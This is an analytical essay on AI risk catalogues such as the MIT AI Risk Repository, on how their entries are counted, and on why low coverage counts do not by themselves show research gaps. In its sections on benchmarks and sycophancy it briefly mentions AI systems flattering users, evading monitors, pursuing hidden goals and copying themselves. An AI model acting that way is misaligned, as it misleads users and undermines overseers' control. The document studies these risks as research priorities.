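# Growing Lists of AI Risks and the Setting of Research Priorities

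## AI risk lists and what it means to set research priorities

An AI risk catalogue is a list of things that could go wrong with artificial intelligence, usually sorted into categories. Universities, governments and companies publish them. Some entries describe harm that happens daily, such as fraud with deepfakes, and others describe events that have never happened, such as a pandemic started with an AI system's help. One widely used catalogue, the MIT AI Risk Repository, held 777 entries in 2024, according to MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, and 1,725 when Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) described it in *The AI Risk Repository*. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page, governments use this work to inform risk assessments, companies use it to build internal controls, and researchers use it "to find underexplored areas of AI risk".

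Suppose a foundation can fund five research projects on AI risk and is choosing from a catalogue of several hundred entries. Its staff could pick the five most alarming entries, the five that most need a response this year, or the five where a research team would make the most difference. These criteria lead to different grants, though people often treat them as the same.

### Risk, hazard, harm and the things people estimate about them

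Risk analysts have never agreed on a definition of risk. Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2018), who wrote the *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* for the field's professional body, concluded from earlier attempts that agreement on one set of definitions "is not realistic", and listed seven definitions of risk. Slattery and colleagues chose the widest, in which an AI risk is "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use a narrower one, the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. Under the wide definition, a chatbot leaking medical records counts as a risk once somebody identifies the possibility. Under the narrow one, it can't be compared with other risks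 until somebody estimates how often it would happen and how much damage it would do. Much of the trouble with long lists starts when people compile them using the wide definition, which suits that task, and then read them using the narrow one, which suits ranking.

A *hazard* is a state or event that can lead to harm, and *harm* is the resulting damage to people, institutions or the environment. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) gives the example of a language model whose outputs encode bias for or against particular groups, which is the hazard. A separate column rates the risk as "critical" because incitement or discrimination could physically or mentally injure several people. Safety engineers often add a third term, the hazardous event. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), on safety arguments for advanced AI, distinguishes the hazard, a potential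 source of harm, from the hazardous event that can cause the harm. With a biased hiring tool, the bias is the hazard, the rejection of a qualified applicant is the hazardous event, and the lost income is the harm. If the same model were used to write birthday verses, the description of the hazard would be the same, but the risk would be much smaller.

An *entry* is one item in a catalogue of AI risks, and it may name a cause, a hazard, a harm or a whole field of concern. Slattery and colleagues extracted both "Privacy risks" and "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information" as entries, though the second is one thing a person might mean by the first. A *category* is a group of entries that somebody treats as one item when counting, rating or funding. "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" is one of the 24 categories in their repository, and it covers risks from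 cheaper malware to lethal autonomous weapons.

*Plausibility* is how credible it is that a described risk can occur at all, and people judge it before they estimate a probability. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* uses plausibility to define an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead" to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Fraud with a cloned voice is clearly plausible, since criminals already commit it. The plausibility of mistreating AI systems is harder to judge because nobody has established whether such systems can suffer. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) encountered this difficulty in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study in which 272 experts answered anonymously over three rounds and saw one another's reasons. Several experts noted that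 their scores for AI welfare reflected doubts about the framing of the question more than a view of its importance.

*Severity* is how bad the harm would be if it occurred. Saeri and colleagues used a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), on which 1 to 99 casualties counted as "substantial" and more than a million deaths, or losses above $100 billion, counted as catastrophic. *Likelihood* is the probability of the harm, and an estimate of it needs a time period to be meaningful. The panel estimated, on average, a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from AI systems with dangerous capabilities over five years if organisations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards.

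The remaining two terms describe the work on a risk rather than the danger it poses. *Tractability* is how much of a problem a given increase in effort would solve. If doubling the money spent on filtering weapons-related text out of training data would make a model much less useful to a terrorist, that problem is tractable. *Neglectedness* is how little effort a problem receives now. If 200 teams worked on deepfake detection and two on collusion between AI agents, collusion would be the more neglected problem. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, combines both with a problem's importance and warns that using the method informally can lead to double counting. For example, a problem that few people have studied may look neglected and, for the same reason, easy to make progress on.

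### Three decisions that people run together

Judging which risk is worst requires only estimates of severity and likelihood. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel roughly this question, and five categories ranked highest: dangerous capabilities, competitive races between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, and false information. The foundation could make one grant for each. In support, it could cite ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management. Saeri and colleagues quote its advice to rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact and then allocate effort to reducing them in proportion to expected harm.

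That advice is less helpful to a research funder than it looks. The panel rated the probability and severity of harm, who is vulnerable, who is responsible, and overall concern, but not what another research project would achieve. The experts' estimates of how far "pragmatic mitigations" would lower each risk are closer to what a funder needs, but they cover measures people could already take. A risk may score high because nobody knows what to do about it, or because everybody knows the remedy and nobody will pay for it.

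Which risk needs action now depends on the time available. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) separates urgency from potential consequences. Urgency rises with the harm already under way, the speed at which it spreads and the shortness of the period in which anyone can still intervene. Consequences depend on how far the harm reaches, how long it lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. Crossing the two gives four situations, each with its own response:

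| | Consequences fairly local | Consequences widespread |
|---|---|---|
| **Urgent** | Rapid response to contain the harm | Safeguards before deployment, with means to intervene afterwards |
| **Less urgent** | Routine management and periodic review | Long-term monitoring and early adjustment |

The judgements are qualitative, with no numerical thresholds, and situations within one category can fall in different cells. Before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake video circulated with the false news that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. The problem was extremely urgent, and the solution was to take the video down, which happened after people reported it. A three-year research grant could at best have helped candidates in later elections.

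The decision to fund or pursue a research project depends on how much less harm to expect with the project than without it. Severity matters because a small improvement against an enormous harm may be worth a great deal. Tractability and neglectedness matter too. It is also easy to forget that somebody has to be able and willing to use the result.

Image-based abuse is a severe risk, but some kinds of further research may do little to reduce it. AI tools that "nudify" photographs or generate sexual abuse material do grave harm to real people, including children. Casper and Mindermann (2026) report that such incidents have greatly increased in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors. They also judge the science "comparatively mature", and say protection is held back by limited standardisation and adoption, and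 by how easily people can strip safeguards out of a model. Funding another detection classifier would therefore probably help less than pressing companies to adopt the existing ones. The same agenda also asks for safeguards that survive when someone retrains an openly released model, and much of that research remains to be done.

Sycophancy is closer to the opposite case. Bengio and colleagues define it as the tendency of AI systems to flatter or validate their users, even with inaccurate or harmful information. Most instances are trivial, like praise for a weak essay. At worst, a chatbot reinforces a vulnerable person's harmful belief, and Casper and Mindermann include suicides among the incidents in which language models have played a part. On the scale that Saeri and colleagues used, a single incident of that kind would rate as "substantial", well short of catastrophic, though effects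 across very many users could add up to something worse. Sycophancy is a good research target. Casper and Mindermann rank methods to measure and prevent it among the most urgent directions for mental health and consumer protection, along with real-world trials of mental-health effects and a gradual rollout, as with a new medicine. A modest project could ask a model the same question while posing as users with opposite opinions, and measure how much the answers shift to match each user's view. A developer could then run that test before each release.

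In both examples, the particular project matters at least as much as the category. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* makes the general point that a crowded field may still contain work that nobody has taken on. A funder who only ranks categories will miss that work.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative separates some of these questions in its guidance for AI assistants. It recommends its repository for questions about what risks exist, the expert survey for questions about which matter most, and an incident tracker for questions about observed harm. The guidance lists no resource for questions about where further research would help most.

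### The case for long lists, and the case against

The most obvious argument for a long list is that it prevents omissions. MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, CSAIL, reported that even the most thorough framework in the repository's first version left out about 30% of the risks found across all of them. Slattery and colleagues later found that the average framework covers 8 of their 24 categories. Some omissions are deliberate. Bengio and colleagues limited their 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capability, so it left out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had addressed. That choice is reasonable, but it does not show that privacy needs no research. However, the argument for a long list succeeds only if someone finds a risk on it that they would otherwise have missed and that deserves funding.

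A shared list may also give people a common vocabulary. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which can refer to a model leaking personal data from its training material or to freedom from government surveillance. Two foundations that both "fund privacy" may therefore be working on unrelated problems, and two that use different words for the same problem may pay for the same study twice. A catalogue can prevent this only if independent readers would file the same new risk under the same heading, which Slattery and colleagues acknowledge they have not yet formally studied.

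Neglect also matters in setting priorities, because funding may achieve more on a topic that few people study. Risks from many AI agents interacting appear in only 7% of the frameworks in the repository, and AI welfare appears in 3%. But a topic that few frameworks include isn't necessarily neglected, since researchers may have studied it extensively under another name.

The first objection to using risk lists to set priorities is that they can make risks look equally important. A spreadsheet gives plagiarism and pandemics one row each. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their repository does not capture likelihood, severity or interactions between risks, so nothing in the rows corrects that impression. How much this misleads readers is an empirical question, and experienced readers may disregard the layout.

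Double counting is harder to correct for because it is less visible. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system which helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", which are both among their five most severe categories. A foundation that made one grant per category could pay twice for work on bioweapons while believing it had funded work on two different risks.

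A long list may also lead a funder to give a little to everything. If a funder with enough money for five projects split it evenly across the repository's 24 categories, each would get about a fifth of a project's funding. Split across all 1,725 entries, each would get 0.3%. A fifth of a trial on chatbots and mental health would probably be too small to detect anything. Small grants can make sense early on, when nobody knows which line of work will succeed, and a disciplined funder may ignore the list's length. Evidence is needed to show that the length of a list, by itself, changes how people divide the money.

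## How a risk catalogue is built and what its entries count

The length of a catalogue depends on what its compilers agree to count. The MIT AI Risk Repository is a good example because Slattery and colleagues published almost every step of their method, including one that went wrong. They searched for documents that list dangers and copied out the lists, rather than looking for dangers directly.

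### From 17,288 records to 1,725 entries

In April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a large index of academic publications, and seven servers where researchers post papers before peer review. A document matched if its title, abstract or keywords contained a term for AI, a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy", and one of the words "risk", "harm" or "hazard". The team also followed up citations and consulted experts, bringing the number of records to 17,288.

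Two reviewers screened 7,945 records and left 9,343 unseen. They first labelled a random sample as relevant or irrelevant, and software called ASReview used their labels to move promising records to the front of the queue. They planned to stop after 50 irrelevant records in a row, provided that four key papers they already knew about had appeared by then. One of the four had not, because a bug had left it several thousand places further back. The reviewers switched to a different model, and the missing paper appeared within its first two records. This check could only reveal the absence of papers the reviewers already knew about, though the second model gave unfamiliar papers another chance to appear.

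The team read 91 documents in full and kept 43, of which 21 came from the database search, 13 from citations and 9 from experts. Between May 2024 and December 2025 people recommended another 122 documents, and the team accepted 31, bringing the total to 74. Somebody suggested 40 of those 74, so the repository's contents depend partly on who knows about the project.

To qualify, a document had to propose its own classification of AI risks across several sectors. The team left out documents that were not in English or that covered only one sector or one kind of risk, such as unfair decision-making. These limits are sensible for a general catalogue, but they exclude much of the most detailed work on any one risk.

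Five people then went through the documents and recorded each category and subcategory of risk as an entry, keeping the original wording. They got 1,725 entries from 72 of the documents and none from the other two.

### Sorting the entries

The team sorted the entries using best-fit framework synthesis, in which reviewers try to fit everything into an existing classification, study what does not fit, revise the headings and try again. To sort risks by their effects, they began with a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which has six areas and 20 subcategories. Many of the first 100 entries concerned the safety and technical failure of AI systems, which the taxonomy did not cover, so the team added a seventh area. In a later round they split "dangerous capabilities" from "AI pursuing its own goals". One draft had a separate heading for lethal autonomous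 weapons, but the final version lists them with cyberattacks and other weapons. The finished classification has seven domains containing 24 categories.

A second classification sorts the same entries by cause. It records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was intended, and whether the risk arose before or after people began using the system. Each of these has an "other" option for unclear or mixed cases.

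The reviewers could place 1,506 of the 1,725 entries in one of the domains and 1,480 in the classification by cause. Of the entries not classified by cause, 136 gave too little information, and the team discarded 87 that did not meet its definition of a risk. One source, for example, listed "governance - regulation" without describing how regulation was a risk. The figures for the classification by cause add up to 1,703, which leaves 22 entries unexplained. The total of 1,725 still includes all of these entries, even the 87 that the team decided were not risks.

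Outside coders have not yet tested this scheme, and within the team only one person coded each entry, discussing it with colleagues where necessary. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that having two people code each entry would reduce error. Two reviewers agreed on 21 of 23 records in a trial, but that trial tested the initial screening, not the coding. Many entries could reasonably go in more than one category. For example, AI-generated disinformation belongs under both "Misinformation" and "Malicious actors & misuse", and the reviewers had to pick one.

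The categories also changed while the catalogue was growing. None of the three early drafts of the classification has a category for risks from many AI agents interacting. According to the coding tables from Slattery and colleagues, five documents cover that category, all added to the repository in April 2025 or later. Perhaps none of the 56 earlier documents discussed the subject. If some did, and nobody recoded them, the reported coverage of 7% is too low.

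### What the total measures

Slattery and colleagues describe their entries as categories and subcategories of risk taken from documents. This is more accurate than "1,725 distinct risks", a phrase they use at one point, because a danger named in ten frameworks can appear ten times.

Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 taxonomy includes the risk "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information", which covers a chatbot revealing somebody's email address or medical history to a stranger. The repository includes this taxonomy and two related ones that the same group published in 2021 and 2023, though Slattery and colleagues describe some of the risks in the three taxonomies as "near-identical". Three other documents in the repository also cover this risk. IBM's AI Risk Atlas calls it "revealing personal information in output". AIR 2024, a catalogue drawn from regulations and company policies,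 has a clause on personally identifiable information, and the US standards institute NIST has an area called "Data Privacy". *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) matches these three entries to a single risk in its own list, treating the IBM and AIR items as exact equivalents and the NIST area as a close one.

These six documents each have at least one entry in the repository's privacy category. About 40 documents have one overall, and the category holds roughly 80 entries, about 5% of the total.

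Those 80 entries cover several different problems. Some concern a model correctly guessing private facts it never saw, while others concern leaks. Galdon Clavell and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leak: disclosure, where somebody gives the model personal data during use and it later reveals the data to another person, and memorisation, where the model repeats data from its training material. They illustrate disclosure with published results for GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. The model revealed email addresses in 0% of trials when simply asked, in 51% after it had seen one example of a model giving an address away, and in 84% after three. They assign their worst severity score to disclosure at a rate of 60%, but to memorisation at 30%, because people whose data was used in training usually don't know they are exposed. An engineer designing privacy tests therefore needs separate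 entries for disclosure and memorisation, but a funder choosing between privacy and bioweapons needs only one entry for both.

Repetition could still be informative if many groups had independently noticed the same danger, but often they probably haven't. Slattery and colleagues report that 20 of the documents are narrative reviews or surveys of existing literature, which may well repeat earlier lists, and that 32 do not describe their method in any detail. Ten mentions of a danger may therefore reflect anywhere from one to ten independent observations.

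The repository's growth shows how much the total depends on the style of the sources. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) gives the approximate figures for each release, and the last column is calculated by division.

| Release | Frameworks added | Entries added | Entries per framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | about 770 | 18 |
| December 2024 | 13 | about 300 | 23 |
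| April 2025 | 9 | about 600 | 67 |
| December 2025 | 9 | about 200 | 22 |

The rounded numbers add up to more than 1,725, so they are only a rough guide. Still, the batch of nine frameworks from spring 2025 added about three times as many entries as another batch of nine. The spring batch added more because it contained some very detailed lists, including IBM's, not because AI had become three times as dangerous.

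Differences in how finely authors divide a subject also distort comparisons between categories. "False or misleading information" and "Multi-agent risks" each account for about 3% of entries, but the first appears in 37% of the documents and the second in 7%. The few authors who split multi-agent risks finely therefore produced about as many entries as the much larger number who gave false or misleading information a line or two.

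Percentages of entries are therefore a poor basis for policy. Writers attributed 42% of the entries to AI systems and 38% to human decisions, and Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address the human share with training requirements and the AI share with technical standards. But these percentages reflect how writers phrase risks and don't measure how much harm each cause produces. Slattery and colleagues are more careful about timing, where writers place 62% of entries after deployment and 13% before it. They note that judging whether this balance is right would require evidence on frequency and severity.

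### Causes, hazards and harms in one list

Duplicates are harder to merge because the entries describe different kinds of things, as some titles of the source documents suggest. One paper lists "sources of risk", another "root causes", and a third "sociotechnical harms". A 2024 paper by Rokas Gipiškis and colleagues, written to support technical standards, catalogues "risk sources" together with measures for managing them. Only 12 of the 74 documents define risk explicitly, according to Slattery and colleagues, and the definitions conflict. One document defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, another as hazard multiplied by exposure and vulnerability, and a third as a negative outcome.

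Galdon Clavell and colleagues object that the repository places "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of diversity in development teams" side by side. In the vocabulary used here, the biased dataset is a hazard, the discriminatory outcome is a harm, and the narrow team is an organisational failing that may help explain both. An auditor needs to tell these apart because she measures the harm, investigates how it might come about, and recommends changes to its cause. They also object that equivalent ideas appear as separate entries, and that the list is too long for planning an audit.

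The authors work for Eticas, an audit firm, and are promoting a rival taxonomy whose testing methods the firm keeps largely private, so they benefit if readers conclude that catalogues alone are not enough. Their description of the repository is still accurate, and they concede that these features are "the cost of comprehensiveness" rather than a flaw in this type of review.

Slattery and colleagues would accept much of this. They copied risks as originally presented to avoid imposing their own interpretation, and they say they traded some precision for comprehensiveness. Rewriting every entry as a harm would have required them to guess what 72 sets of authors meant. It would also have removed useful information, because a project on making models robust might reduce a dozen different harms, and a funder reading only a list of harms could easily overlook it.

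Grouping the entries into 24 categories hides many of the duplicates, but the categories still mix different kinds of entries. Suppose a bank rushes out a lending model to keep up with a competitor. No regulator examines the model, it performs badly on applicants unlike those in its training data, nobody can explain its decisions, and qualified people lose loans because of their ethnicity. The repository has a category for each part of this: competitive dynamics, governance failure, lack of robustness, lack of transparency, and unfair discrimination. A reader who estimated the harm in each category and added up the results would count the same lost loans five times.

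### Catalogues built in other ways

Yi Zeng and colleagues built AIR 2024 from eight government regulations and sixteen company policies. According to Galdon Clavell and colleagues, Zeng's team extracted 314 types of risk, arranged them in four tiers, and used them to build a safety benchmark. A company can trace each type to the wording of a regulation or policy, which helps with compliance. But the catalogue will miss any danger that no regulator or company has written down.

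IBM's AI Risk Atlas groups risks by stage of building and using a system, under input, inference (when the model produces its answer) and output. It has further groups for non-technical risks and AI agents. This suits developers, who can look up the stage they are working on. It is less convenient for regulators, who tend to organise rules by the harm they want to prevent.

Eticas has an explicit rule for what counts as one risk. Its auditors split an item when assessing it would take two different methods, and merge two items when they would always test them together. Galdon Clavell and colleagues arrive at 70 risks this way and have published 32 of them. They count worse outcomes for protected groups as one risk that can take four forms, including barriers for disabled people and poorer service for some users. In the MIT repository, the same risk corresponds to two categories, unfair discrimination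 and unequal performance across groups.

The rule tends to exclude whatever an audit cannot measure. When the Eticas team compared their list with the twelve risk areas in NIST's profile for generative AI, they found that it covered seven directly, four partially and intellectual property not at all. They also admit that the list is most developed for the sectors they have audited most often.

Incident databases, such as the one the MIT AI Risk Initiative runs alongside its repository, record reported events. When Samsung employees accidentally gave ChatGPT confidential company information while asking for help with code, that was one incident, but in the repository it is only an example of a category. If criminals defraud a thousand people with cloned voices, an incident database could hold a thousand records, but the repository would gain no entries until another author wrote a framework.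 Frameworks contain many entries for an AI-assisted pandemic, although no such incident has been reported.

The two approaches can be combined. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's December 2025 release includes one framework based on 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI and another based on 135 involving chatbots. Such lists are better grounded in experience than a survey of other people's lists, but they depend on what people notice and choose to report. A job applicant may never learn that a model rejected her, so her case is less likely to be reported than a public deepfake.

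| Catalogue | What one item is | What makes the count rise |
|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | A category or subcategory in a published framework | The team adds a framework, especially a finely divided one |
| AIR 2024 | A type of risk in a regulation or company policy | A regulator or company names another type |
| Eticas taxonomy | A risk that one test method can assess | Auditors meet a risk that needs its own test |
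| Incident database | A reported event | Somebody reports another event |

The counts of 1,725, 314, 70 and 499 use different units, so they are not estimates of the same quantity. A larger count also does not imply broader coverage. In the coding tables from Slattery and colleagues, the 314 types in AIR 2024 cover 11 of the 24 categories, while the 20 subcategories from Weidinger and colleagues cover 13.

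### What a single framework leaves out

The same tables provide the best evidence for a large catalogue. Frameworks cover an average of 8 of the 24 categories, and none covers them all. The fullest, by Gipiškis and colleagues, covers 20, leaving out unequal performance across groups, the pollution of the information ecosystem, the devaluation of human effort, and AI welfare.

The average looks low partly because the team derived its 24 categories from the combined contents of the documents, so any single document was likely to miss some. When Slattery and colleagues measure the same documents and entries against their seven broad domains instead, the average document covers 67%. Some authors also chose a narrow scope. A 2025 paper on multi-agent risks, for example, covers only one category.

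Even broad, widely read frameworks have large omissions. The 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, one of the most cited in the repository, has no entries on attacks against AI systems, competitive races, governance failures, or AI systems pursuing goals of their own. A 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues covers three of those four but omits privacy and discrimination. The first covers 13 of the 24 categories, the second covers 6, and together they cover 16. A reader would need a third framework, or a catalogue, to find the other eight, which include AI security, overdependence on AI for decisions, and the difficulty of explaining what a model does.

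## How coverage counts are turned into research gaps

Once a catalogue of risks has fixed categories, researchers can check which ones other work leaves out. They have done this with government documents, benchmarks (standardised tests for AI models) and scientific papers. They count how many items address each category, call the categories with low counts gaps, and often recommend work to fill them. A category's *coverage* is the share of documents, tests or papers that address it.

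The argument from a low count to a recommendation has four steps, each with its own assumptions:

1. Choose a list of risks and a collection of documents, tests or papers. The collection has to include most of the relevant work, or at least a fair sample of it.
2. Count how many items address each category. The count is useful only if one item represents about as much work as another, and if whoever labels the items can recognise a risk under any name.
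3. Call the low counts gaps. This requires a baseline, meaning a view of how much coverage each category should have. People who don't state one usually end up assuming equal coverage.
4. Recommend work on the gaps. This assumes that few mentions mean too little work, and that more work would reduce the harm.

Uneven coverage of AI risks does not by itself show a research gap, because some risks warrant more study than others. A hospital with 50 studies of heart disease and one of hiccups does not need 49 more studies of hiccups, since heart disease is far more serious.

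Slattery and colleagues make part of this argument for their own repository. They write that a full taxonomy can help companies and governments "prioritize and know where to place controls", even though the repository records neither likelihood nor severity. The claim holds if it means only that nobody can prioritise a risk they have overlooked. The repository lists the risks, but the reasons for ranking one above another have to come from elsewhere. Because AI welfare and multi-agent risks appear in so few frameworks, Slattery and colleagues suggest only that future taxonomies might need to expand. That would make the lists more complete, but it would not settle whether anyone should fund more research on either subject.

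### What goes into a count

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) counted risks in 684 US federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. The documents came from AGORA, an archive of laws, proposals and other policies that deal directly with AI. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored how each document covered the repository's 24 categories: not at all, minimally (a few sentences at most) or well (typically a paragraph or more, with specific measures). The security of AI systems appeared in 332 documents, more than any other category, while multi-agent risks appeared in nine and AI welfare in none. Most mentions were brief, and no category was covered in detail in more than half of the documents that mentioned it.

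The MIT AI Risk Repository team, which labelled the archive, warns that the model tended to record coverage whenever a document used governance-related language. The count of 267 documents on "governance failure" may therefore be too high, even though the scoring rules excluded documents that only describe how governance works.

The archive also leaves out most laws that apply to AI but don't mention it. Fraud laws, for example, apply whether or not the fraudster used a chatbot. Finance appears in only 93 of the 684 documents, but as Hung and colleagues acknowledge, financial firms already operate under heavy general regulation. Their count also gives a narrow proposal the same weight as a major executive order.

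In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) counted test questions instead. They used six benchmarks, five of which large AI developers commonly use, with 194,955 questions in total. A language model labelled each question with the capabilities and tendencies that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to assess. The model's labels agreed well with human experts' labels on a sample of 597 questions. The researchers then grouped the labels under four large-scale risks. Loss of control accounted for 844 questions (0.4% of the total) and harmful manipulation for 88.2%.

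Both figures depend heavily on the grouping. Of the 844 questions on loss of control, 813 carry the label "misalignment", which leaves only 31 others. Prandi and colleagues found that the misalignment questions mostly test knowledge of ethical theories, using material from philosophy exams. A model could describe utilitarianism accurately and still disable the software that monitors it.

The figure for manipulation is inflated in a similar way. It consists mainly of questions about bias and hallucination, which is when a model presents false statements as fact. Any factual exam question that a model might get wrong can count as a test of hallucination, so the researchers ended up counting ordinary exam questions as tests of manipulation. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, concern a model's ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive, which is a smaller share than for loss of control.

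The six benchmarks had no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication, or doing AI research. Prandi and colleagues call this "alarming". The count covers only these six benchmarks, and other tests exist. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that can use tools and take actions. Six of the 40 mainly test autonomy and control. One of them, RepliBench, has 86 tasks on whether an agent could copy itself to other computers. Another, SHADE-Arena, tests whether an agent can pursue a hidden harmful goal while appearing harmless to a monitor.

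All six date from 2025 or 2026, so some may have appeared too late for Prandi and colleagues to include. They also left out confidential evaluations by outside organisations, such as METR and Apollo, because they were asking whether public benchmarks could show compliance with the EU code. The zeros matter for that question, but they are much weaker evidence that nobody is studying self-replication. Counting questions also ignores how much work each one takes to build, and a task that requires an agent to acquire computing power and install itself there takes far more than a multiple-choice question.

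The table compares three risks across the three collections. The categories do not match exactly, but the differences are too large to result from that alone.

| Risk | US federal documents (Hung and colleagues) | Questions in six benchmarks (Prandi and colleagues) | Agent benchmarks mainly about it (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions between AI agents | 9 of 684 (1%) | 0 of 194,955 | 9 of 40 |
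| Unreliable performance | 261 of 684 (38%) | 36,258 of 194,955 (19%) | 0 of 40 |
| AI escaping human control | 38 of 684 (6%) | 844 of 194,955 (0.4%) | 6 of 40 |

Unreliable performance is among the best-covered risks in two of the collections, but in the third it is the only one of ten categories with no benchmark of its own. Part of the reason is that the researchers define reliability differently. Prandi and colleagues admit that "reliability" in their data is a catch-all for many kinds of failure. Li and colleagues wanted benchmarks that check, for example, whether an agent behaves equally safely when someone rewords a request. A funder who read only one of these studies could reasonably conclude, depending on which one, that reliability needs no more tests or that it needs them more urgently than any other risk.

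### Choosing a baseline

If 24 categories were covered equally, each would get about 4%. Nobody seems to defend 4% as the right share, but it is hard to call 0.4% a gap without some share to compare it with. Prandi and colleagues come close to endorsing equal coverage when they propose a new benchmark with "balanced" coverage of every category in the EU code.

Equality is a poor baseline because some risks arise far more often than others. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 benchmarks, show how large the differences can be. In their data on real chatbot use, about 1 query in 17 concerned sexual content and 1 in 2,000 concerned self-harm. They multiply each frequency by the share of such requests that a model fails to refuse. For Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, this gives about one unrefused request per 110 queries for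 sexual content and one per 90,000 for self-harm, a difference of roughly 800 times. (Two of the four results printed in the paper do not match its formula, so these figures apply the formula directly.)

Testing risks purely in proportion to their frequency would be worse than testing them all equally, since one bad answer about self-harm can lead to a death. A sensible baseline also needs to account for severity. According to Yu and colleagues, only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates.

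Yu and colleagues also sort the benchmarks by how well people understand the risks they test. They find that 170 test known risks with predefined triggers, such as a fixed set of prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Another 33 search for new ways to trigger failures that researchers already anticipate. Five cover problems that are familiar elsewhere in machine learning but safety researchers rarely consider, and two look for unforeseen behaviour. They call this a "pronounced imbalance", though they describe their exact counts as indicative.

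Some imbalance is unavoidable, because nobody can write a fixed test for a failure that nobody has imagined. The better argument for exploratory work is that the two exceptions between them revealed unexpected behaviour, including agents that followed one another like a herd. One used language models to write new tests, and the other let several agents interact. Their findings would be a good reason to fund more such work even if there were already 50 benchmarks of this kind.

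Hung and colleagues use a better baseline than equality. They compare their counts with ratings from the panel that Saeri and colleagues surveyed, whose members scored how vulnerable each of 14 economic sectors is to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). For each pair of a risk and a sector they calculate:

*divergence = (rating − 1) ÷ 4 − share of the documents on that risk that also mention the sector*

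Finance received a median rating of 5 for fraud, which becomes 1 on the new scale. Only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the divergence is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. (An appendix gives the fraud category the description of the weapons category and the other way round, which leaves some doubt about which documents the 20% refers to.)

The divergence for fraud and finance would be zero only if every document on fraud mentioned finance. Even a sector with a middling rating of 3 would have to appear in half of the documents on a risk to score zero. The 684 documents mention about four of the 14 sectors each on average, and the experts rated most sectors above 2.5, so most scores are bound to be positive. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that divergence is "positive for most pairs by construction", so a positive score does not show that a sector has received too little attention. They ask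 readers to use the scores only to rank sectors against one another.

The ranking also needs care, because a sector's score doesn't show whether its coverage falls short of its ratings or exceeds them. The authors calculate the score by squaring the sector's 24 divergences, averaging them and taking the square root. Squaring gives extra weight to large mismatches, but it also removes the minus signs. If one sector's share of the documents falls 0.3 short of its rating for every risk, and another's exceeds its rating by 0.3 every time, both score 0.3, though only the first could have been neglected. A reader has to look at the separate divergences to tell the two apart.

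A second version of the score also accounts for detail, by replacing the share of documents with the geometric mean of that share and a measure of how many mentions are detailed. If 20% of the documents on a risk mention a sector and 40% of those mentions are detailed, coverage is 0.30. If none are detailed, it drops to 0.14. Finance and health care have the largest mismatches on this version, and the information sector and national security also look worse than on the first. The ranking stays much the same when the authors change their assumptions about detail or leave out AI welfare, which no document mentions. The ranking is therefore more robust than the size of any single score, though it still depends on what the archive includes.

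### From few mentions to too little work

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six US universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 1,178 concerned safety or reliability. The team then searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight areas: medicine, finance, commerce, misinformation, accuracy, copyright, disclosure and influence on users' behaviour. These areas accounted for 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers. A paper written half by company staff and half by others counted as half a company paper.

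These percentages are shares of all research on generative AI, including papers only about making models more capable. They look less dramatic when compared with the share for all safety and reliability research, which was only 16% of the company papers and 12% of the university papers.

The keywords also miss relevant work. The medical search used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so a paper on whether chatbots misdiagnose patients might not match. The search for influence on behaviour included "sycophancy" and "persuasion" but apparently no terms for loneliness or emotional dependence. Strauss and colleagues report finding no papers on addiction or on relationships with chatbots. That would be a striking result, but someone would have to read the papers most likely to cover these topics to confirm it.

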